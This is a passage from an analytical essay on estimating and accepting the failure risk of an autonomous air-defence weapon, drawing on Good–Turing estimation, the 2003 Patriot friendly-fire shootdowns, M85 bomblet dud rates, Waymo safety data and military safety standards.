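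One test per class would be enough if the battery responded the same way to every aircraft in a class, but the dead-transponder class shows that it may not. Running more tests per class and including a frequency for each class would also solve the problem, but this would require the long test that coverage was meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues liken a system's operating domain to an operational profile without the probabilities.

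### Three kinds of omission

A list can omit a combination of factors that the simulator already models. The helicopter, the flares and the friendly jammer might each have their own tests, but nobody thought to test them together. A search program can find this case because it can combine any settings the simulator offers. Random simulated demands can also find it if the generator sometimes produces all three at once.

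A factor can also be on the list but with too narrow a range. Suppose the simulator never puts more than ten aircraft in the zone, because that was the most in any exercise. After a large raid, sixty return within a few minutes, and the battery's tracking software begins to confuse them. No search will find this fault until an engineer raises the limit. The limit is easy to raise, but the radar model may be unreliable with sixty aircraft if nobody has checked it against real data for more than ten.

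The hardest omission to find is a phenomenon that the simulator cannot represent. Suppose the simulator deletes an enemy missile as soon as an air-defense battery hits it. In reality, the wreckage keeps falling and reflecting radar, and the battery may assign the missile's track to a friendly aircraft nearby. No simulator setting produces wreckage, so searching longer or widening the parameter ranges cannot reveal this fault. Someone has to see it in a live trial or think of it beforehand, and then add wreckage to the simulator.

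Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told a NASA workshop that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" (Koopman, 2018, *Software Risk and Autonomy*). This is right about phenomena missing from the simulation, but slightly too strong for unlisted combinations of the conditions it includes, since a search can produce combinations that surprise its designers.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

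Records of real encounters are not limited to what a simulator can represent, and they give some idea of how much is missing. Suppose the programme has records of 10,000 encounters with friendly aircraft and has sorted them into types. Twelve of these types appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of encounters:

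12/10,000 = 0.12%.

The method goes back to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) recounts. If one of the 10,000 encounters is picked at random, the chance that its type does not appear among the other 9,999 is exactly 12 in 10,000. The method works because the next encounter has almost the same chance of being a new type, as long as it comes from the same distribution.

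This estimate is 120 times the required failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The battery may still correctly identify most aircraft in situations that nobody recorded. But a campaign of 20,000 demands would include about 24 such encounters, and to meet its requirement the battery could mistakenly fire in no more than 1 in 120 of them, even if it made no errors in other encounters.

Engineers cannot test the battery on types they have never seen. The closest substitutes are the 12 encounters whose types appeared only once, provided that nobody used them to develop the software. If the battery handles all 12 correctly, the upper bound on its firing rate for new types is 22%, so new types could still cause about 265 failures per million demands. Applying the rule of three to 10,000 encounters without a failure gives almost the same bound, 300 per million. The Good–Turing estimate shows how often to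 expect new types, but it hardly reduces the testing needed to show that the battery handles them correctly.

The estimate is also uncertain. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that the estimator requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution but varies considerably in small samples. If the number of types seen once varies roughly like other counts of rare events, a count of 12 is compatible with a true figure between about 0.06% and 0.21%. *The Voice of Optimization* uses a bound that holds for any distribution, but for 10,000 encounters at 95% confidence it adds about 9 percentage points to the estimate, which is far too loose to help the battery.

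The result also depends on how analysts define a type. If they record every descent angle to a hundredth of a degree, nearly every encounter is its own type and the estimate approaches 100%. If they only distinguish fast aircraft from slow ones, the estimate is zero. Ideally, the battery would behave the same way towards all aircraft of one type, but nobody knows beforehand which classification achieves this.

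In war, the most doubtful assumption is that encounters keep coming from the same distribution, because war changes how often known scenarios occur and introduces new ones. He and colleagues distinguish natural variables, such as weather, from adversarial ones, whose distribution depends strongly on the system under test. Peacetime records may be a fair guide to new kinds of weather, but not to a decoy that an enemy will design next year because of how the battery behaves. Good–Turing estimates based on simulated encounters are even more limited, because they measure only how much variety the scenario generator has left to produce, which in the earlier example would never include falling wreckage.

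### Heavy-tailed surprises

Koopman argues that fixing surprises as they are found may never make a system safe enough. In his example, a driverless car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
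| Share of kinds seen in testing | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | far more, if all repairs work | 1.01 million |

In the second case, the developers fix about a thousand faults, but the car is hardly any safer. Koopman calls this a *heavy tail*, meaning that a very large number of rare events together pose a substantial risk.

The same could be true of the battery. Suppose it has 20 failures per million demands, and the programme runs a million. If four causes each produce five failures per million demands, the engineers have about a 97% chance of finding all four. If there are 20,000 causes and each produces one failure per billion demands, the engineers will again see about 20 failures, but repairing the causes of those failures would lower the rate only to about 19.98 per million.

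The engineers can tell these cases apart by checking whether causes repeat. With four causes, most or all will appear more than once, and the Good–Turing estimate for unseen causes will be close to zero. With 20,000 causes, nearly every failure will have a different one, and the estimate will be about 20 per million, which is correct. This may be the best use of the method for a weapon, though it works only if the simulator can produce the causes and someone can tell whether two failures have the same cause.

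*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a related method that replaces the Good–Turing estimate with an upper bound on the probability of failure modes that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas Good–Turing bounds hold only at a time fixed in advance. To compare the two, the paper treats 4,961 recorded sessions from a data set called SWE-Chat as the whole population and simulates 1,000 evaluations with 3,000 randomly drawn sessions each. The true probability of an unseen failure mode can then be calculated exactly, which is not possible for a war.

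It is uncertain whether driverless cars face a heavy tail. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in his 2018 slides, and nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly new kinds of surprise become rarer as fleets drive more. The closest evidence is a study covered in Zhao and colleagues' survey, which found that test cars in California had fewer and fewer *disengagements*, in which the automated system gives up control or a human takes over. But that count includes both common and rare problems, so it could fall quickly while developers fix the common ones and then level off.

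Recent robotaxi incidents do not settle the matter either. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many involve fairly common situations, such as encounters with school buses, which Waymo's cars have had difficulty handling. These failures are in the body of the distribution rather than its tail. But they are evidence against another assumption in Koopman's example, that every repair works. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses.

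The better argument for a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in a practically unlimited number of ways. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. An air-defence crew faces similar ambiguities. A low, fast aircraft that does not answer radio calls is more likely to be a damaged friend if a raid left from the airfield an hour ago. A list of aircraft, speeds and transponder states would not include the earlier raid.

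In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that autonomous vehicles need a way to detect surprises. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen add that industry standards concentrate on identified hazards and carry over assumptions from vehicles with human supervision. Neither that focus nor those assumptions suit a vehicle that drives itself in an open world.

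### Restricting where the weapon may fire

Even if nobody can list every dangerous condition, the programme can reduce how many the battery meets. Carmakers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The programme could set one for the battery that excludes, for example, heavy jamming, more than ten aircraft in the zone, and the hour after a raid. Outside this domain, the battery may fire only if its crew decides it should.

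Suppose such limits exclude 1,000 of the 10,000 recorded encounters, including 9 of the 12 whose types appeared only once. The estimated share of new types among the remaining encounters falls to 3/9,000, or about 0.03%. The crew would have to handle a tenth of the traffic, and the battery would encounter new types only about a quarter as often. That reduction is worth the extra work for the crew, but the share is still 33 times the required failure rate. The estimate is also likely to be too low if analysts chose the limits after looking at those 12 encounters, so they should check it against new records.

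The limits work only if the battery or its crew detects when conditions cross them. Jamming strength is measurable, but the battery may miscount sixty aircraft as nine. A car outside its limits can often pull over, whereas a battery that stops firing leaves the airfield undefended. An enemy may therefore deliberately push conditions outside the limits.

Handing the decision to people is what robotaxi companies do when a car asks a remote assistant for help. Koopman considers this necessary for most uses today and lists four things that have to go right:

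1. The car recognises that it needs help.
2. The assistant understands the situation.
3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve it.
4. The assistant does not make a dangerous mistake, which the car could not correct.

Koopman considers the first a major unsolved problem, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The third may be worse for the battery, because an assistant can take tens of seconds to understand a traffic scene, and an incoming missile may leave less time than that. Koopman also warns that an event such as a power cut can make many cars request help at once. An air raid would likewise send battery crews many requests at once.

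Designers can also restrict the weapon's actions directly. Koopman recommends a simple checking program, much like the battery's separate safety channel. One of his examples is the speed limiter on the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, an 8.5-tonne robotic vehicle for the US Army. Such a checker can work without identifying why the main software made a mistake. The channel's rule against firing into a civil air corridor protects an airliner there whether the mistake was caused by falling wreckage, strange jamming or something nobody has imagined, as long as the battery has the aircraft's position right.

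### Monitoring the weapon in use

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define a monitoring process before they release a vehicle. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe on-board recorders that can capture emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the process also includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

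The battery's operators could record every friendly aircraft whose threat score came close to the firing threshold, every time the crew overruled the software, and every encounter that fits no existing type. Counting the encounters of new types would directly test the Good–Turing estimate. If the peacetime records still apply, the first 1,000 encounters of a campaign should include about one of a new type. If there are ten, conditions have almost certainly changed, and the commander has a reason to switch off the autonomous mode before the battery has fired on anyone. Unlike a count of dead transponders, this warning can work even if nobody has found the fault beforehand.

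It requires someone to sort the encounters correctly and quickly during a battle. It also doesn't protect against the first encounter of a new type, which the battery has to handle before anyone can add that type to a list.

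## What happened when test predictions met combat

Something much like the hypothetical battery's one known fault happened in a real war. On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was not answering IFF (identification friend or foe), the military system that queries an aircraft much as civil radar queries a transponder.

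The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. Patriot's software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. A descending aircraft with no IFF response met them. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to engage early and trust the system, so they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

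The board named eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board suspected that poor communications had contributed to this. Two safeguards that appear independent may therefore have failed from one cause. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the battery's crew had acted within the rules.

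The board lists "autonomous" operation among the factors, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters. The software picked the target and people fired the missile. The second shootdown, on 2 April, came closer to an autonomous engagement. Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the human factors in both accidents, gives the following sequence in *Patriot Wars*.

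1. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before any launch.
2. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
3. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare.
4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
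5. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its own seeker picked up the F/A-18.

The precaution taken after the first accident thus contributed to the second. The official account has a different emphasis. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official account's public summary found that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but did not explain the misidentification.

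If Hawley is right, Patriot reacted to a missile that wasn't there, and the F/A-18 happened to be nearby. The usual way of testing the hypothetical battery would have missed this fault, because it checks only whether the battery misjudges a friendly aircraft in its zone, and Patriot had not misjudged the F/A-18 before launch. Even a million simulated aircraft would not reveal such a fault unless the simulator also generated false tracks.

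### What the tests before the war had shown

None of these public accounts gives a rate of wrongful engagements predicted before the war, but they do show that the problem was known. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and that another exercise in April 2002 included simulated engagements of friendly forces. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

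Testers had established that such failures exist, but nobody seems to have worked out how often they would occur in a war. The operational tests were not designed to measure that. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* counts only four such tests for the newest interceptor, the PAC-3, and they measured mainly whether missiles hit their targets. The Pentagon's test office reported in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* that it had only one of the simulators it needed, which limited testing to one battery at a time. The office was still asking for more simulators in the following year's report, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, so that testers could load the system with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft".

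Over 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while up to 62 American and allied Patriot units were deployed and engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1 and describes Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even very accurate software produces a lot of false alarms. If it mistakes just 1 friendly sortie in 4,600 for a missile, the screen will show as many false missiles as real ones, and a crew trained to trust the screen will treat them alike.

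The inference therefore failed mainly because the operational profile in combat differed from the one in testing. The classification criteria suited a worldwide range of missiles, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The battery in the field also differed slightly from the one the Army had tested, because it lacked some of its communications and codes. More trials of the same kind would probably have made little difference.

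### Two shootdowns, three failure rates

It is surprisingly hard to say how often Patriot failed, even with hindsight.

| Counted per | Number | Shootdowns as a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagement | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sortie | 41,000 | 49 per million |
| Sighting of a friendly aircraft by a battery | 2 million (assumed) | 1 per million |

The number of sightings in the last row is a guess. The Defense Science Board says only that there could have been millions, and that even a very improbable failure could therefore lead to a shootdown. Sightings come closest to the hypothetical battery's demands, since each battery has to judge every aircraft that comes within range. Patriot missed the battery's requirement of 10 failures per million by a factor of five when counted by sorties, but it might have met the requirement when counted by sightings, even though it shot down two aircraft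 in a month.

With only two shootdowns, the rate per sortie could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 180 per million. If the rate were exactly at the hypothetical limit of 10 per million, 41,000 sorties would still produce two or more shootdowns about 6% of the time, so the count alone doesn't firmly show that Patriot was worse than the limit. The causes the inquiries identified are much stronger evidence, because each would have persisted until somebody fixed it.

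Against missiles, Patriot did better in combat than in its tests. In the four operational tests, two of seven PAC-3 missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow and the other four missed or failed to launch. In the war, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims nine intercepts out of nine, while the Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable. The two records aren't directly comparable, because Boese reports that the older PAC-2 made most of the combat intercepts and the PAC-3 only two. The Iraqi missiles were also relatively slow, although the Board considered their short range a challenge.

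Combat conditions are realistic, but combat results also need checking, because someone has to determine what happened in each engagement, often with worse instruments than a test range has. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army said Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scud missiles it targeted, and later cut the number of warhead kills to 24, according to the Los Angeles Times. Congress's auditors found that the strongest evidence supported only about 9% of the reported intercepts.

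### A bomblet with a tested rate and a field rate

The M85 is a bomblet, or submunition, that Israel Military Industries designed for artillery shells. It selects no targets, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but it allows a comparison that Patriot does not. Each shell scatters 49 bomblets that should explode on impact. If a bomblet's impact fuse fails, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off seconds later. Bomblets that still don't explode are called duds and can kill civilians long after a war.

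The manufacturer of the M85 bomblet claimed a dud rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared a large Norwegian test from 2006 with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after the war that summer. At three sites, they could work out how many shells had opened normally, and so how many bomblets had fallen.

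| | Norwegian test | Three sites in Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| Bomblets | 9,408 | at most 392 |
| Duds | 104 | 42 |
| Dud rate | 1.1% | about 11% |
| Share of duds that were fully armed | 9% | about 50% (whole study) |

Chance cannot explain the gap. The test was large enough to put its dud rate between about 0.9% and 1.3%, and at 1.1%, the three sites together should have had about four duds. The rates at the three sites were also similar, at 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

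Site selection is a more serious concern. Clearance teams only hear about places where somebody has found duds, and King and colleagues acknowledge that this skews their sample. However, at the tested rate, 42% of shells would leave at least one dud, and those shells would have an average dud rate of about 2.6%. Sampling only contaminated sites would therefore explain a small part of the difference between the test and combat rates, unless the teams had been sent to the very worst sites. Humanitarian priorities, rather than the number of duds, determined which sites they cleared. King and colleagues don't offer 10% as an average for all M85s in Lebanon, and they mention another site where a clearance organisation estimated 1.5–3%, though it expected a fuller search to find more.

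The publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, campaigns against cluster munitions. But one of the authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, the test figures come from the Norwegian military, and some of the choices favour the weapon. For example, the analysis excludes shells that failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the rate at the third site from 12% to 25%. Norwegian People's Aid maintains in its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) that no newer cluster munition changes the main conclusions.

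Several differences between the test and the war could have contributed:

- The test range was flat, hard gravel, which helps impact fuses work. Soft ground and vegetation make them fail more often. However, the ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard too, so this is probably not the main reason.
- Stronger propellant charges make shells spin faster, which damages more bomblets. The dud rate in the test was 1.5% at the strongest charge, and Israel has guns that can fire a stronger one still.
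- The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were older than the tested ones, although King and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.
- Soldiers in combat make mistakes that a test crew has time to avoid.

The last row of the table suggests that the failures in Lebanon were partly of a different kind from those in the test. A fully armed dud is one whose impact fuse and self-destruct mechanism have both failed. In the test, this happened to about 0.1% of all bomblets. If half of the 42 duds in Lebanon were armed, the rate there was about 5%, or fifty times higher, while duds that had never armed were only about five times as common as in the test.

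The test provided little evidence about such double failures. Because the impact fuses worked so well on gravel, the self-destruct mechanism was needed only 35 times in 9,408 trials, and it failed in nine of them. Testing the hypothetical battery's separate safety channel has the same weakness, since ordinary traffic rarely requires it to act.

A test with thousands of trials and a narrow statistical range can still be wrong by a factor of ten, and this applies to software tests too. The tenfold gap should not be used as a correction factor for software, though, because decision software has no ribbons to tangle or explosives to age.

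### A prediction that held up, at least in direction

Driverless cars are a more encouraging case. Before Waymo removed the human drivers from its cars, it estimated how often the cars would have crashed if the drivers had not intervened. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), whenever a driver took over, engineers simulated what the software would have done from that moment and checked whether the car would have hit anything. Where necessary, they also simulated how other road users would have reacted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparing the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers. Waymo considered neither simulation nor road driving enough on its own to decide whether the cars were ready.

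*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a second set of tests, which ran the software through more than 13,000 scenarios and compared it with a model of how a reference driver would respond. The resulting score measures performance relative to that model, not a crash rate. One new software release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor but still met the acceptance criteria.

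The later safety record of driverless cars is good. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 7.1 million driverless miles in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A follow-up over 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that insurance claims were also lower than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles, by 88% for property damage and 92% for injuries.

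Unlike the M85's figures, these cannot be compared with the predictions because the measures differ. The 2020 data include every minor contact in the Phoenix area, while the later comparisons count injuries, police reports or insurance claims in several cities. The scenario tests don't produce a rate per mile, and the software changed over the years. Nobody seems to have published a predicted crash rate next to the observed rate for the same roads, software and definition of a crash. The cars did well against human drivers, as predicted, but it is unknown whether Waymo's simulations gave the right number.

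Waymo also had advantages that the hypothetical battery lacks. It could test on the streets where its cars would later work, and other drivers are not trying to cause crashes. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings, a robotics professor, cites self-driving cars as a reason not to rely on simulation alone for weapons.

### A recent shootdown at sea

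On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Janes, the Navy released its investigation a year later, along with reports on three other incidents from the same deployment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many problems, some of them systemic, that contributed to the shootdown and a near miss.

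We can't count this as a failure of an autonomous weapon without evidence that software, rather than the crew, selected the aircraft. It is a reminder that crews make this mistake too. To judge whether the hypothetical battery is worse than a crew, we would need crews' failure rate per friendly aircraft, which depends on the number of friendly aircraft that ships like the *Gettysburg* tracked without firing.

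### What the public record leaves out

Nearly every public case lacks that number. A shootdown leads to an inquiry and news reports, while an aircraft that a battery correctly ignores leaves at most an entry in a classified log. Collecting more publicised failures therefore increases the numerator of the failure rate but leaves the denominator unknown. The M85 study could avoid this problem only because every shell holds exactly 49 bomblets and the duds stay where they fall.

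The cases are also a biased sample of predictions. Suppose a military has 100 types of weapon. In combat, 95 perform as they did in tests and five fail ten times as often. Inquiries make four of those five public, along with two of the 95 that worked. Four of the six weapons in the public record would then have done far worse than in tests, and a reader might conclude that tests are usually wrong, although they were wrong for only 5% of the weapons. The Patriot and the M85 show that a prediction can fail badly, and how, but not how often this happens.

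Secrecy can bias the record in the other direction. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. In April 2003, after both shootdowns, a spokesperson told Boese about the mistaken engagements in the 2000 and 2002 exercises. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving automated systems. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, which would not appear in any count of shootdowns. Errors that harm people on the other side may never become public.

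Even published accounts can contain errors or conflict. The database's entry on the F/A-18, *Incident 445*, wrongly attributes the Army's Patriot to the Navy. It also describes an operator firing two missiles, whereas Hawley describes an automatic launch. Someone counting failures of autonomous weapons would include or exclude this case depending on which account they read.

The hypothetical battery's programme could do better by recording every demand, but one campaign could still discredit its prediction more easily than confirm it. Suppose the programme predicts 5 wrongful engagements per million demands. If the battery fires on two friendly aircraft in a campaign of 20,000 demands, the prediction is in serious doubt, because that many failures would have only about a 0.5% chance of occurring if it were correct. A campaign without a failure would be much weaker evidence. A battery ten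 times worse than predicted would also have a clean campaign 37% of the time, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of only 150 per million. Confirming the requirement of 10 per million would take 15 clean campaigns against the same kind of traffic.

The programme can get an answer faster by logging near-threshold threat scores, provided that it predicts those scores beforehand. If it expects 20 friendly aircraft to reach a score of 0.8 and logs 60, either the simulator or the assumed traffic is wrong, even if the battery has shot no one down. A count close to 20 would be mildly reassuring, but it would not test for false tracks like the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

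## Accepting a weapon by failure probability or by worst case

Before any campaign has tested the battery's predicted failure rate, officials have to decide whether to field it. An *acceptance criterion* is the rule they use to judge whether the evidence is enough. Some criteria limit how often a weapon may fail, while others are based on its worst failures, however rare, so the same evidence can satisfy one criterion but not another.

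We can compare the two criteria using the earlier case, in which the analysts are 90% confident that the battery's failure rate is 5 in a million. They assign the other 10% to the possibility that the simulator misses a cause of failure, which would make the rate 1 in 1,000.

### A ceiling on the failure probability

The battery's requirement is a ceiling,

p ≤ 1/100,000,

where p is the failure probability per demand. Nobody knows p exactly, so the officials must also decide what kind of statement about p they will accept:

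- **Best estimate within the ceiling.** The battery passes, at 5 in a million.
- **Average over both possible rates within the ceiling.** The battery fails, at about 104 in a million, or roughly 1 in 10,000.
- **At least 95% confidence that the rate is within the ceiling.** The battery fails, because the analysts are only 90% confident.

If a contract doesn't specify which figure to use, the manufacturer will presumably choose the best estimate. The average seems better, because it is the probability that the battery will fire on the next friendly aircraft, given what the analysts believe. If the officials required only 90% confidence, the battery would pass even if the missed cause made it fire on every aircraft it encountered, because the confidence rule ignores how bad the remaining 10% is.

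A numerical ceiling works well for fuzes, the devices that set off shells and warheads. The American military's safety standard for them, MIL-STD-1316, allows at most a 1 in a million probability that a fuze arms or explodes before anyone starts the arming sequence, for example by firing the shell. It also requires at least two independent safety features that respond to different physical conditions. One might unlock only under the acceleration of firing, and another only when the shell spins.

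This design makes the number testable. If each lock fails at most once in 1,000 tries and the two fail independently, both fail together at most once in a million. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 failure-free tests of each lock instead of 3 million of the whole fuze. They can afford to test thousands of fuzes and can reproduce the conditions that matter, such as drops, heat and vibration in transport. The locks don't have to recognise anything, and an enemy has little influence over a shell in a depot.

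The battery has almost none of these advantages. Its separate safety channel relies on the same radar as the main software, so one bad radar track can cause errors in both. The fuze limit also covers only premature explosions, so it does nothing to prevent failures to explode, like those of the M85 bomblets in Lebanon.

### A matrix of severity and probability

Most American weapons programmes assess hazards with MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety. Its eight steps include identifying hazards, reducing the risks and formally accepting the remaining risk (Gill 2012, *MIL-STD-882E*). According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, the process must also cover the hazards of autonomous weapons.

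Engineers give each hazard one of four severity categories and a probability level, and a matrix turns the pair into a risk level. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest category. The standard offers these numbers as an example:

| Probability level | Chance of occurring in the life of one item | Risk level if catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | at least 1 in 10 | High |
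| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | below 1 in a million | Medium |

The risk level in the matrix determines who has to accept the risk, and no level is forbidden. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one goes to the service's top acquisition official.

Suppose the battery's life is one campaign. At the best estimate of 5 wrongful engagements per million demands, it has a 10% chance of at least one in its lifetime. That is just under the boundary between "probable" and "frequent", so the risk is high. A battery exactly at its requirement would have an 18% chance, and its risk would also be high. If an engineer enters the rate per demand instead of the chance per lifetime, a wrongful engagement is classed as "remote" and the risk drops to serious.

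The levels are also so wide that "remote" covers both a probability of 2 in a million and one of 900 in a million. Splitting a hazard can lower its rating. If engineers divide a catastrophic hazard with a probability of 2 in a million into three equally likely hazards, each is rated "improbable" and needs only the programme manager's signature, though the total risk is the same.

The standard does not use probability to assess software risk. Its reason, as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, is that software reliability cannot be estimated in the same way as hardware reliability. Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has. Whitford's slides on the standard list five categories of control, from "autonomous" to "no safety impact". Severity and control together determine the *level of rigor*, which Whitford defines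 as the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence in the software.

The battery's firing software would need the highest level, because it can kill and acts by itself. The programme would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Adding an independent safety channel with time to intervene wouldn't lower the level, but requiring the crew to complete every launch would lower it by one.

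This approach avoids inventing a failure rate, but it mostly regulates engineers' work rather than the weapon's performance. Two batteries could go through identical analysis and testing and still differ a hundredfold in how often they fire on friendly aircraft. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes a different matrix for the whole system that replaces probability with the effectiveness of the safety measures. A block on launches would then presumably rank above a warning to the crew. This ranking helps in choosing between measures, but it still can't show whether the battery meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

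Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that leaving out the software's failure probability can direct effort to the wrong part of a system. Suppose an accident happens if software and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup fails 1 time in 100 and the third part 1 time in 100,000. If engineers treat the software as practically perfect, the third part looks like the main problem. But if they can justify only a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the software, the probability that it and the backup both fail is 1 in 10,000, ten times that of the third part failing. Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks an estimate to within a factor of ten would be good enough for such decisions. He doubts that standards will ever require one, because the estimation methods don't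 suit every kind of software.

### No known failure within stated limits

A simple alternative is to reject any weapon with a known fault that nobody has dealt with. Let D be the set of conditions in which the battery may fire by itself, and K the set of conditions known to make it fail. The rule is then:

accept only if no condition is in both K and D.

The battery fails this test because of the diving aircraft with dead transponders. It passes if the engineers block launches at such aircraft or leave the decision to the crew. However, its average failure rate falls only from about 104 to about 100 in a million, because a missed cause of failure may remain.

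The rule also favours programmes that don't look for faults. If nobody had run the search, K would have been empty and the battery would have passed unrepaired. The rule therefore has to require a minimum amount of searching, preferably by people who don't work for the manufacturer.

A stricter version counts unknown failures too. Let m(x) be the safety margin in condition x, meaning the firing threshold of 0.9 minus the highest threat score. The *worst-case rule* is:

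accept only if m(x) > 0 for every x in D that involves a friendly or civil aircraft.

If D includes everything physically possible, no useful battery can pass. A friendly pilot could switch off the transponder and fly exactly like an attacker, giving the battery the same data in both cases. The battery would then have to fire on both aircraft or on neither, so it can be sure of passing only if it never fires. An unrestricted search for the worst case will nearly always find something like this.

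The worst-case rule therefore needs a limit on what counts as plausible. If the officials ignore any condition rarer than 1 demand in 100,000, someone has to estimate how often each condition occurs, which the rule was supposed to avoid. The result also depends on how engineers define a condition. The dead-transponder class makes up 1 demand in 10,000, so it counts, but if they divide it into twenty equally common ranges of descent angle, each makes up 1 in 200,000 and none counts.

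The officials could instead consider every combination of up to two faults. They would still be relying on probability, because they would be choosing two over three in the belief that three faults rarely occur together. The Tornado shootdown involved three faults: the aircraft's silent IFF, the battery's missing communications equipment and the battery's missing IFF codes. A limit of two would have excluded that case, even though the battery's two faults may have had a single cause.

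Far-fetched cases cause little trouble for a probability rule because they hardly affect the total. But any doubt about the operational profile, the simulator or missed causes makes the verdict doubtful too. If the failing class makes up 1 demand in 500, for example, the battery fails even on the best estimate. A programme that wants to pass can look for a more favourable profile. The worst-case rule is harder to manipulate this way once D is fixed, and its verdict stays the same if an enemy deliberately creates the dangerous condition.

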